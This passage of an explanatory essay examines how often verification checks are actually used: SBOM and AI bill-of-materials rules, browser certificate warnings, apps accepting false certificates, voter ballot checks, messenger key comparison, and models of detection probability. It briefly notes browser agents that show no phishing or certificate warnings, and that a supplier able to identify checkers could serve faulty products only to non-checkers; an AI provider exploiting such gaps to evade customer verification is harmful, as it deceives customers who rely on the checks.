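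Even a correct alert helps only if someone receives it. In ENISA's survey, security teams and developers were the main users of SBOMs, at 34% each, while purchasing departments accounted for 5%. Yet purchasing staff negotiate with suppliers and decide what contracts require. If they file the SBOM with the contract and nobody tells the security team, the company cannot benefit from it. Respondents also named unclear ownership of the process and a shortage of skilled staff as obstacles. Some 28% of respondents, and 36% at large organisations, saw SBOMs mainly as a mandatory burden. A company with that attitude may well stop once it has produced the document.

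### Two policies that leave checking optional

The Cyber Resilience Act becomes fully applicable in December 2027. According to ENISA's summary, manufacturers must create an SBOM for every digital product they sell in the EU, keep it up to date, and use it in their own handling of vulnerabilities. They must show it to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. A customer who wants the SBOM will generally have to negotiate for it.

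There is a good case for this arrangement, because the manufacturer has the source code, can find out whether the flawed part of dicer ever runs, and can send every customer a fix. Customers who lack the staff to read an SBOM lose little by not having one, but they depend on the manufacturer to investigate and fix flaws and on the authorities to notice if it doesn't. The Act's minimum is also modest, since the SBOM need only cover top-level dependencies, the components that the product uses directly. An SBOM that met this minimum could have left out Log4j in products that included it only through another component.

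In the United States, the push for SBOMs began with an executive order in May 2021. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, a 2022 memorandum required federal agencies to obtain a statement from each software producer that it followed official guidance on secure development. Under the memorandum, each agency could decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well. Researchers often describe the 2021 order as requiring an SBOM from every company that sells software to the government, which is stricter than the rules that followed.

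Memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), withdrew the government-wide requirement for agencies to collect producers' statements on 23 January 2026. It criticised the old rules as "unproven and burdensome" and as putting compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software. They may also write contracts that require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request, which for a cloud service should describe the live system that customers use. Even before the memorandum, agencies had no government-wide duty to collect SBOMs.

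The EU rule should ensure that an SBOM exists, but it doesn't require that the customer receive it. The American rule lets a government agency demand one, but the agency has to put the term in its contract and then make the request. Neither rule requires the customer to run a scanner or act on the results. The number of SBOMs will probably rise sharply as the EU deadline approaches, but the increase will be very weak evidence of how many customers check them.

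### Inventories of AI models and datasets

The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors added 36 fields to SPDX, which were released in April 2024. For a model, the fields cover its version, licence, design, training, test results and known limitations. For a dataset, they cover where the data came from, how it was collected and processed, and whether it contains biases or sensitive information.

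A recipient can check only some of the information in an AI bill of materials. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a sample for a program that predicts cancer risk, which gives the model's hash and names a cancer registry dataset as its training data. A hospital that received the model could compute the hash to confirm that it had the listed version, but it could not tell from the model whether the supplier had trained it on that dataset. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the file, so they cannot check the hash either.

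The standard formats also leave out some details a careful recipient would want. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found no clear place in SPDX 3.0 or CycloneDX 1.6 for a hash covering the whole model folder, for evidence of who published the model, or for quantization, a way of shrinking a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Suppliers can add such details, as the cancer example does for quantization, but a recipient's software may not find them.

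Two proposals would let recipients check more of the list. *TAIBOM* (2025) adds signed records and hashes of datasets, so that a recipient who has the data can detect later tampering. *AIBoMGen* (2026) has a neutral platform record the datasets, settings and resulting model during training, so that the recipient relies on the platform's record rather than the model developer's word. This could be an improvement if the platform is independent, though the recipient still has to verify the record.

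There is little evidence that anyone uses these inventories. None of the machine-learning practitioners surveyed by Stalnaker and colleagues knew of a bill-of-materials format for AI systems or datasets. The survey was done before the SPDX fields came out, so awareness has probably grown.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate 97,940 AI inventories from public Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the basic structure that the format requires, but information about limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often sparse or missing. A customer who asked for an inventory today might therefore get a valid file with little in it about safety. Because the researchers generated the files themselves, the study doesn't measure how many developers publish inventories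 or how many customers read them.

The nearest thing to evidence of use comes from the SPDX project. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners and tried the format's new fields at one multinational company. The fields covered the company's ethics and legal checklists and let it partly automate its handling of AI models and data from outside suppliers. This shows that an organisation can use such an inventory, but it is a single case, and the format's designers ran the study.

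## Certificate warnings: when the software checks and a person decides

A browser checks a website's certificate automatically whenever it opens a secure connection, whereas somebody has to decide to scan an SBOM. If the certificate check fails, the browser usually stops and lets the user decide whether to continue. That decision belongs to the fifth step of verification, acting on a failed check. Browsers can record these decisions, so researchers know far more about this step for website certificates than for signatures or software inventories.

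### What the browser checks

When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the connection. Encryption is of little use if an impostor is at the other end, so the browser first requests the site's certificate. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) describes the checks that follow. The browser tries to trace the certificate through a chain of signatures to a certificate authority, an organisation that the user's device trusts to vouch for websites. It also checks that the certificate names the right site and has not expired. If any check fails, the browser shows a warning before it loads any of the page.

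Suppose an attacker controls the wifi in a café and poses as a customer's bank. The attacker normally can't get a trusted certificate in the bank's name, so the browser shows a warning. But the same warning appears when the owner of a genuine site forgets to renew a certificate, or when the clock on the customer's laptop is wrong. The browser often can't distinguish an attack from a mistake, so it leaves the decision to the user.

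The check depends on the authorities keeping their private keys safe. A security researcher told Google that the private keys of eight authorities run by the company eMudhra had been compromised, according to a notice listed with Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Anyone who holds such a key can make certificates that pass the browser's check until browser makers stop trusting the authority. Public logs of certificates can help people discover these forgeries.

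### How people responded in 2013

Security experts used to assume that users ignore warnings, and laboratory studies seemed to confirm this. In one study, between 55% and 100% of participants continued past a certificate warning, depending on the browser and the website. But when other researchers repeated that study, more than 40% of their participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

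In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to browser warnings during ordinary browsing. They recorded 25.4 million warnings between late April and early July 2013, using statistics from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share them. The count included certificate warnings, malware warnings (about sites that might infect the user's computer) and phishing warnings (about sites that try to trick users into giving away information such as passwords).

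| Warning | Firefox: share continued past | Chrome: share continued past |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back more often than they continued for every kind of warning except Chrome's certificate warnings. The claim that users ignore warnings is therefore too broad, although the exception accounted for 16.7 million of the 25.4 million warnings. The Firefox certificate figure is less reliable because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings, shown to people trying out pre-release versions.

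These figures are shares of warnings, not of people, and they exclude warnings that users could not bypass. Nobody could tell which warnings came from real attacks, so the 70.2% does not mean that 70.2% of attacks succeeded.

Part of the gap between the browsers came from how they counted. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and record that the user clicked through 50% of them, while Chrome would show ten and record 90%. Chrome also blocked users from continuing to certain important sites, such as PayPal, and left those warnings out of the count. Users may be most careful on such sites, so the omission could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

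Some users in the study seemed to pay attention to the warnings. Chrome users continued past 81.8% of warnings about an unknown authority but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. However, 47% of those who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, and users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of warnings.

Technical skill did not make people more cautious. Linux users, whom the researchers took to be more skilled on average, continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The Linux users may have been confident that they could protect themselves. An assurance scheme that relies on its more expert customers to respond properly should measure whether they do.

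### Redesigning the warning

Google then tested how much of the gap came from the warning's design. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to the standard warning or one of six alternatives, and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days. Three alternatives added a picture to Chrome's warning: a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light. The other three were a copy of Firefox's warning, that copy without its picture of a person, and that copy in Google's house style.

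The pictures made almost no difference. Users continued past 67.9% of the standard warnings and between 66.5% and 68.9% of those with pictures. The rate was about 56% for all three versions of the Firefox warning. The copies required an extra click, but 98% of users who made the first click also made the second. Firefox's real warning also had a final confirmation box, where about 15% of users turned back. Allowing for that box, the researchers estimated that design accounted for 12 to 20 of the 37 points.

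In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe the next redesign, which was meant to help users understand the warning or, failing that, at least get them to turn back. They replaced the technical wording with "Your connection is not private" and a short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also made the button for turning back bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". To separate the effects of wording and layout, they also tested the new text in the old layout. The table shows adherence, the share of warnings at which users turned back.

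| Version of Chrome's warning | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new layout accounted for nearly all of the increase in adherence. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone probably does not explain the rise. By 2017, Acer and colleagues were citing an adherence rate of 70% for Chrome, whereas four years earlier users had clicked through most warnings.

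Users still did not understand the warning. In a survey, researchers asked which of two things might happen to someone who ignored it while checking email, a hacker reading the email or the computer getting malware. Only 49.2% of people who saw the new text correctly chose the hacker, which was no better than guessing, though other browsers' wording did worse. When asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website, 18% correctly chose bank statements, while 65% chose everything on the list, including documents on the person's computer.

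A supplier can therefore protect customers who don't understand a check by making the safe choice the easy one. But those customers will be poor judges of when to make an exception and are unlikely to send the supplier a useful report of what went wrong.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose browsers show 10,000 certificate warnings, of which 10 are caused by real attacks and the rest are false alarms. The true proportion is hard to measure, partly because an attacker who controls a connection can block the browser's error report.

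If users turn back at every warning, they avoid all 10 attacks but also give up 9,990 harmless visits, or 999 for each attack avoided. If each lost visit wastes five minutes, users lose about 830 hours in total, or 83 hours per attack. Heeding every warning is then worthwhile only if the average attack would do more harm than losing 83 hours. An attack that empties a bank account might well do that much harm, but one that reveals someone's searches in a library catalogue probably would not.

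Now suppose that users turn back at 30% of warnings, as Chrome users did in 2013, and that they are no better at spotting real attacks than false alarms. They stop three attacks and lose about 3,000 harmless visits. If they turn back at 62% of warnings, they stop about six attacks and lose about 6,200 harmless visits. The redesign protects more people, but users still lose 999 harmless visits for each attack they stop. If the browser could instead remove 9,000 of the false alarms, they would lose 99 harmless visits, or about eight hours, per attack stopped.

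Akhawe and Felt acknowledge that clicking through a false certificate warning may be safe and sensible. Website owners often expect visitors to click through such warnings. Acer and colleagues cite a survey of 755 web developers whose sites had certificate errors. Two-thirds said they had set up the faulty certificate deliberately, for example on a site meant only for testing.

The researchers who ran the 2014 experiment still wanted users to turn back. They argued that it is often difficult or impossible to tell an attack from a misconfigured server, so turning back is safer. They also hoped that losing visitors would push site owners to get valid certificates. On this view, a user who turns back at a false alarm accepts a small inconvenience that helps reduce false alarms for everyone.

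Averages also obscure the danger to the people most at risk. Syrian users saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked people using Facebook, and users in China saw them during attacks on Google and GitHub. If a Syrian user had learned from hundreds of false alarms to click through warnings, doing so during the attack would have been a serious mistake.

The argument for ignoring warnings is strongest for a little-known site that has never had a valid certificate. It is much weaker for a bank or a large email provider, which rarely makes such mistakes and has more to protect. Users seem to understand some of this. In the survey for the 2015 redesign, they rated an attack as more likely when the warning appeared on a banking site than on a film site. But important sites are not always well run. In Acer and colleagues' study, governments ran 65 of the 100 websites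 whose own errors caused the most warnings, so people were learning to click through warnings on sites where they might pay their taxes.

### Leaving fewer decisions to users

Browser makers have since tried to ask users less often, and on some sites they removed the choice. A website can use a standard called HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security) to tell browsers never to connect without a valid certificate. If the check fails, the browser offers no way to continue. In the 2013 study, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings could not be bypassed, compared with 1% of Firefox's. By 2017, users of modern browsers could not click past a certificate warning on facebook.com.

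Failing closed is easier to accept when false alarms are rare, so Google also looked for their causes. Acer and colleagues analysed 361 million error reports that Chrome users volunteered over a year. Website owners' mistakes caused only about half of the errors that the researchers could classify automatically, and users' own devices and networks caused the rest. On Windows, wrong clocks accounted for about a third of the reports. On Android, more than a third came from websites that sent an incomplete certificate chain.

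Google solved most of the Android problem without involving users, by having Chrome fetch the missing certificates itself. The share of Android errors with this cause fell from 36% to 3%. For wrong clocks, Chrome began showing a message that told users to correct the clock and didn't let them continue. Users corrected the clock before leaving the message in 53% of cases, compared with 3.9% when Chrome showed the general certificate warning. The researchers expected these and two smaller changes to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings. An AI provider could do similar work on its attestation failures before asking customers to act on them.

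Browsers also used to show signs that a connection was safe, such as a lock in the address bar or the name of a company whose identity an authority had checked more thoroughly. These signs relied on users noticing when they were missing. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at the lock when browsing normally. In another study, the company name did not affect the decisions of 28 participants. Chrome and Firefox removed the company name from the address bar in 2019, and Chrome replaced the lock with a neutral icon in 2023.

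Now that the lock is gone, Chrome treats a secure connection as normal and warns users when a connection isn't secure. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the share of pages that Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and has changed little since. In October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before connecting to a public site without HTTPS. Previously, Chrome relied on a "Not Secure" label in the address bar. Users can overlook that label, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

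Google designed the new warning to appear rarely. Chrome doesn't ask again about a site that the user visits at least every two weeks, and by default it doesn't warn about local addresses such as those of home routers. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the early rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. These figures don't show what users did when warned, and they cover sites without HTTPS rather than sites with faulty certificates, so they don't update the adherence rates from the earlier studies.

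Certificate warnings may become more common for a while in 2027. From 15 March, Google plans to have Chrome stop trusting authorities that sign certificates with a widely used type of key called ECDSA P-256, as part of a move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. Google says visitors to sites that still depend on such an authority will then see a full-page warning. If many site owners miss the deadline, their visitors will see warnings on sites that nobody is attacking, and may get used to ignoring them again.

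### When an AI agent is using the browser

All these designs assume that a person sees the warning. That is no longer always true, because people now use AI agents to browse for them. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that the web's protections assume that the user sees each page and performs each action.

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight popular agents in late 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*, six showed no warning when sent to a known phishing test page, and two showed none for revoked certificates. Years of work on the layout of warnings cannot help users when no warning appears. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* recommends that the user, not the agent, decide whether to click through a certificate warning. Returning the decision to the user also brings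 back the problem of false alarms, now for someone who handed over the task to avoid such interruptions.

### Apps that accept any certificate

Phone apps also use certificates to check the servers they connect to, but their developers can replace the phone's standard check with their own code. If that code is faulty, the app may run a check on every connection and still accept an impostor.

In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in popular Android apps from Google Play and a Chinese app store. They had an AI agent tap through each app as a user might, while their server intercepted the app's connections and presented false certificates. Of the 37,349 apps tested, 8,374 (22.4%) accepted at least one certificate they should have refused.

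The researchers used three tests. In the first, they signed the certificate with an authority they had made up, which the phone did not trust. In the second, they presented a valid certificate for a different website. In the third, they added their own authority to the phone's trusted list to see whether the app would accept only a particular certificate or authority specified in advance. An app can fail the third test while making all the ordinary checks, so the 22.4% may overstate how many apps get those checks wrong.

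The figure may also miss some faulty apps. In a trial on 100 apps that the researchers had also tested by hand, the best settings found 90% of the vulnerable ones. However, a vulnerable app can still make most of its connections properly. In the hand-tested group, about 17% of the vulnerable apps' connections were faulty.

One common fault was an empty trust manager. When an app connects to a server, Android passes the server's certificate to code called the trust manager, which should raise an error if anything is wrong. An empty one contains no checks, so it never raises an error, and Android treats the certificate as valid. A developer might write one to get an app working with a test server and forget to remove it. Phala's attestation verifier, which skipped the signature checks, had a similar fault.

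Yang and colleagues traced 41% of the vulnerabilities to libraries from other companies or projects, so a developer could write a correct check and still ship an app that accepted false certificates through a library. Some of the faults affected logins and the delivery of new code to the app, where an impostor could do great harm.

Users have no decision to make in these cases, because the app never shows a warning. It would work normally with either the genuine server or an attacker's. The only way to expose the fault is to deliberately give the app a bad certificate and see whether the app accepts it, which ordinary users have no reason to do. The median vulnerability had lasted more than 1,300 days.

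## Checks done by hand: votes and messaging keys

Browsers and phone apps check certificates automatically, though some do it badly. Other checks happen only if a person starts them. Voters who want to know whether a machine recorded their choice correctly have to check for themselves, and so do two people who want to know whether somebody is intercepting their messages.

A check done by hand can fail because the person doesn't look, looks but misses the fault, or notices it and tells nobody. In each case the organiser hears nothing, just as if there were no fault. Researchers therefore have to plant faults or interview people to find out which failure is most common.

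### Estonia's vote check

Estonia has let people vote over the internet since 2005. During the 2011 election, a student wrote malicious software that could block or change a vote on the voter's computer without the voter noticing. International observers recommended that officials consider a way for voters to detect such changes, and Estonia introduced one in 2013 (Heiberg and Willemson, 2014, *Verifiable Internet Voting in Estonia*).

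The check needs a second device, because a computer that had altered a vote could also display a false confirmation. The voter's computer encrypts the vote using a random number and sends it to the election server. The computer then displays a QR code containing the random number and a reference to the stored vote. The voter scans the code with an official phone app, which downloads the encrypted vote and encrypts each candidate on the list with the same random number until one result matches. The app shows that candidate's name, and the voter checks whether it is the one they chose. If voters instead typed in their choice and the app answered yes or no, a corrupt app could display "yes" every time without checking anything.

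Voters can check their i-vote up to three times within half an hour of voting, according to Valimised.ee's official instructions, *Checking of an i-vote*. These limits make the checking app less useful to someone who bribes or threatens a voter and wants proof of the vote. Voters can also vote again later, which cancels the earlier vote.

| Election | Share checked | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
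| 2013 local | 3.43% | Votes cast online |
| 2014 European | 4.04% | Votes cast online |
| 2023 parliamentary | 5.5% | Votes cast online |
| 2024 European | Nearly 10% | People voting online |

The first two figures come from Heiberg and Willemson, and the third from Hilt, Sein and colleagues (2023), in *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended Verifiability in the Estonian I-Vote Protocol*. The last comes from *I-voting*, a page where Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) calls it the highest rate up to that time. The switch from counting votes to counting voters explains little of the rise, because few people vote online twice. Dividing the 2013 checks by the online votes that officials finally counted gives 3.51%, only slightly more than 3.43%. For the October 2025 local elections, Valimised.ee lists 270,818 online votes, about 46% of all votes, but its participation figures don't include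 the number of checks.

All four percentages measure the third step, running the check. The server can record that a phone fetched a vote, but not whether the voter read the name on the screen.

Ignorance of the check explains only part of the low rate. In a survey after the 2023 election, 68.3% of online voters knew that they could check their vote. The QR code is also a well-timed reminder, since it appears as soon as they vote, and Heiberg and Willemson estimated that the phone would need no more than five seconds. But the instructions tell voters to install the app before they start voting, so someone who first thinks of checking when the code appears still has to install it.

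Many voters also don't see what they would gain from the check. Hilt and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had voted online. Only two had ever tried the check, and one of them had failed after scanning the code with the wrong app. When the researchers asked what the check was for, some said it would catch a voter's mistake in choosing a candidate, and others mentioned system errors or a bad internet connection. None said that their own computer might have changed the vote, which is the main reason for the check. Seven thought it was not crucial for voters to check. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the electorate, but people who don't suspect their computer have little reason to fetch a second device for the check.

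Checks by even a few per cent of voters may be enough to expose widespread tampering if the attacker can't predict who will check. Farzaliyev, Krips and Willemson describe ways to predict this in *Developing a Personal Voting Machine for the Estonian Internet Voting System*. Voters' age, habits and other characteristics give some indication. Malicious software could also hold back a vote and block it only if the voter closes the voting program at once, which suggests that they haven't scanned the code. Attackers could then target the voters least likely to detect tampering, rather than tampering with votes uniformly.

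Voters may not always check their vote on a separate device. Heiberg and Willemson suspected that most people would vote and check on the same computer if they could, which was one reason for putting the check on phones. Estonia's electoral committee decided to allow voting by phone in the 2027 parliamentary election, but the Supreme Court ruled it out in November 2026, according to ERR's *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting in 2027* (2026). Under that plan, some voters might have voted and checked on the same phone, and malicious software on it could have changed the vote and still displayed the name the voter expected.

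### A mock election with dishonest machines

Many American voters make their choices on the touch screen of a ballot-marking device, which prints a paper ballot that the voter carries to a scanner. If the device prints the wrong name, auditors who later recount the paper will count the wrong name too, because only the voter knows what the ballot should show.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) tested how many voters would notice a wrong vote on their printed ballot. They set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and reprogrammed used voting machines to change the vote in one of the 13 contests on every printout. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new type of voting machine. An observer recorded who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and the researchers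 counted how many participants told a poll worker about the error and how many could identify it in a survey afterwards.

| What participants were given | Number of people | Looked | Identified the error in the survey | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 39.7% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
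| At the scanner, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| At the scanner, a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 38.7% | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the reminder at the scanner | 13 | 100% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question at the scanner | 21 | 95.2% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

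Without a prompt, about 36 of the 91 participants looked at their ballots, seven could identify the error and six told a poll worker. Most errors therefore went unreported because participants didn't look or didn't notice. Those who noticed nearly always spoke up, perhaps because a poll worker was standing beside the scanner.

A quick look at a printed ballot is a weak check. Participants who noticed an error took an average of 121 seconds between printing the ballot and handing it in, compared with 43 seconds for the rest. Real voters may spend even less time. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in a real polling place, where half the voters did not inspect their ballots and the other half spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

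People can find these errors if they have to look for them. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants had to compare their printouts with the list they had voted from. They made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) had already concluded from an earlier experiment that voters mostly can check their ballots but mostly don't.

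The timing of a prompt mattered in the Ann Arbor study. Eleven of the 30 people in the sign experiment never noticed the sign, and a reminder at check-in came before voters had anything to review. Once people have made their choices on the screen, they tend to feel they have finished. One participant, asked at the scanner about reviewing the printout, replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." Some participants believed the machine had already recorded their vote electronically, so they did not realise an error on the paper would matter.

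Prompts at the scanner worked better. When reminded that the paper was the official record, 92% of participants looked at it, but only 16% reported the error. The largest gain came from adding a list that participants could compare with the printout. Developers checking a signature likewise need to know which key to expect.

The 85.7% figure comes from only 21 people, and it was the only significant improvement in reporting. The researchers had also chosen the candidates on the lists at random, so participants may have been checking carefully that they had followed instructions. Of the 34 people who received a list, 26 followed it exactly, and 73% of those noticed the error, compared with one of the other eight. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that voters bring their own lists, but they did not test whether this works equally well.

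### Comparing security codes in a messenger

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt each message so that only the recipient can read it. The sender's app does this with the recipient's public key, which it gets from the company's server. If the company were dishonest or its server were hacked, the server could send a key of its own, read each message, and pass it on encrypted with the recipient's real key, while both people saw a normal conversation.

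To rule out a substituted key, the two people can compare a security code that their apps compute from the keys. They meet and scan a QR code on each other's phones, or they read the numbers aloud over a call. If the codes match, nobody has substituted a key. They have to compare codes again when one of them reinstalls the app or gets a new phone, because this changes the key and an attack would look the same.

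*Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, by Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, reports that laboratory studies have found that users can't compare messaging keys unless they are told about the comparison in advance. In one study it cites, people who had been told still took about 11 minutes to find and complete the comparison. In an earlier experiment, described in *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), the same group watched 36 pairs of participants look for the comparison in three popular apps. The paper reported that some apps made it quicker to find than others, but the difference was not significant after USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2017) corrected the statistics.

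Eleven minutes is a long time to spend on a conversation that already seems to be working, and outside a laboratory nobody tells users to do the check. The researchers therefore modified Signal to prompt users to compare codes and to make the comparison simpler. In *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!*, a later study with 42 participants, Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues (2019) tried automating part of the check by using people's social media accounts to help confirm their keys.

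In 2023, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage introduced automatic key checks that use logs of users' keys. Users can still compare codes by hand, but the companies no longer rely entirely on them to do it.

### Getting a problem reported

A voter who finds an error can often fix it by voting again, without officials ever hearing about it.

In the 2015 state election in New South Wales, Australia, people who voted through the iVote system could phone a service that read their vote back to them. The electoral commission announced that 1.7% of iVote users had done so and that none had identified an anomaly. More than a year later, it emerged that 10% of the attempts had failed to retrieve any vote, according to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017). If 10% of all 280,000 iVote votes had been faulty, the result for at least one seat could have changed. The callers may have kept quiet, or the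 commission may not have counted their complaints. Either way, the commission's announcement left the public believing that the check had found nothing wrong.

People who notice a problem often blame themselves or assume a technical fault. Hilt and colleagues asked interviewees to imagine that the phone showed a different candidate from the one they had chosen. Eight said they would suspect a technical error, and eight said they would doubt their own actions. Only two said they would suspect tampering with the system. In Ann Arbor, where the machines had changed every ballot, five of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the survey thought it might have been their own mistake. Three participants said they would not know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election.

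Estonia's instructions may also delay reports. A voter who gets an error message should first vote and check again on the same computer, then try another computer, and email or phone officials only if the check keeps failing. This filters out simple mistakes, but if malicious software has infected only the first computer, the check will succeed on the other one and the voter may never report the problem. The instructions page has no advice for voters whose app shows the wrong candidate's name. Still, four people phoned the helpdesk in 2014 when a fault in the iPhone version of the checking app made it look as if some votes were missing from the server.

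Officials then have to decide whether to believe the report. Bernhard and colleagues point out that a voter can't practically prove that a machine misprinted a ballot, since the voter could be mistaken or lying. Estonian politicians worried that opponents of online voting would falsely report failed checks, though Heiberg and Willemson saw no sign of this in the first two elections. Software checks involve no secret ballot, so a developer who finds a bad signature can send the file and the signature to other people, who can repeat the check and get the same result.

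## When a few checking customers protect the rest

A supplier whose customers rarely check can argue that a few checkers are enough, because one customer's failed check can serve as a warning to all the others. The argument holds for some faults but not for others, depending mainly on how many customers a fault reaches.

### The chance that somebody checks

Suppose a fault reaches k customers, and each of them checks with probability p, independently of the rest. One customer fails to check with probability 1 − p, so all k of them fail to check with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one customer checks is therefore:

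1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.0005, one customer in 2,000 checks, which matches the upper limit Docker gave for the share of pulls that used its signature check. If a uniform fault reaches 10,000 customers, the chance that at least one of them checks is about 99.3%. For 100 customers, the chance is about 4.9%, and for a fault targeted at a single customer, it is 0.05%. Small groups need a much higher rate. At 5.5%, the rate for Estonia's online votes in 2023, the chance for a group of 100 would be 99.7%.

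A popular product can therefore be fairly safe from uniform faults even if hardly anyone checks it. But the formula depends on several assumptions, any of which can be false.

Customers often don't decide independently whether to check. Suppose the 10,000 customers work for 100 companies, 100 at each, and every company checks either for all its staff or for none. The average checking rate is still 0.05%, but there are only 100 separate decisions, so the chance that somebody checks drops from 99.3% to 4.9%. Docker's figure may well include clusters like this, since a company that turned on signature checking in its build system would have checked many pulls.

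The verifier also has to work. If each checker's verifier has an independent 50% chance of missing the fault, the chance of catching a fault that reaches 10,000 customers is still about 92%. If all the checkers use the same program, and it has a 50% chance of containing a bug that hides the fault, the chance falls to about 50%, and adding more checkers won't raise it. Shared bugs do happen, as when the public registry of AI providers inherited the gap in Phala's verifier.

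The checker also has to report the failure, and other people have to act on the report. If this happens for only one checker in ten, the chance of a useful warning about a fault that reaches 10,000 customers falls to 39%. One in ten may not be too pessimistic, since few of the Estonian voters interviewed said they would suspect tampering if the checking app showed a wrong name.

The formula also leaves out time. If customers receive the product one after another and one in 2,000 of them checks it, the first check comes, on average, with the 2,000th customer. Reaching that customer takes 72 seconds for a package with 100,000 downloads an hour, but almost four years for a specialised service that gains ten customers a week. Even a quick warning comes too late to protect data that an attacker has already copied.

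Finally, the formula holds only if the supplier can't tell who checks. A supplier who can recognise the checkers can send them the genuine product and everybody else the faulty one. The chance of detection is then zero, however many customers check. Recognising the checkers may not be hard if customers have to request the evidence separately, because the supplier can see who asks for it and send the faulty product only to those who never do. Customers' software could hide the checkers by always requesting the evidence, even when nobody examines it.

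### Why a sensible customer might not check

So far we have taken the checking rate as given, but customers choose whether to check. Game theorists model this choice with the inspection game, which they have also applied to tax audits, fare dodging and arms control.

In a simple version, a supplier decides whether to cheat and a customer decides whether to check. If the supplier cheats and the customer doesn't check, the supplier gains g and the customer loses L. A check costs the customer c, which is less than L, and it always finds the fault and prevents the harm. A supplier caught cheating pays a penalty F.

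| | Supplier is honest | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Customer pays c; supplier gets nothing extra | Customer pays c; supplier pays F |
| Customer doesn't check | Nobody gains or loses | Customer loses L; supplier gains g |

Neither side can settle on a single choice. If the supplier were always honest, the customer would stop checking to save the cost. The supplier would then start to cheat, the customer would start checking again, and the supplier would return to honesty. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to change.

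Let q be the probability that the supplier cheats. A customer who checks pays c, and one who doesn't check loses qL on average. If one of these were smaller, the customer would always choose it. A customer who sometimes checks must therefore find them equal, so c = qL, and the supplier cheats with probability:

q = c/L

Now let p be the probability that the customer checks. A supplier who cheats gains g with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p, while an honest supplier gets zero. The supplier finds the two options equal when (1 − p)g − pF = 0, so the customer checks with probability:

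p = g/(g + F)

For example, suppose a check takes $1 of staff time, an undetected fault costs the customer $1,000, cheating earns the supplier $10, and getting caught costs the supplier $990. The supplier then cheats on 0.1% of deliveries, and the customer checks 1% of them.

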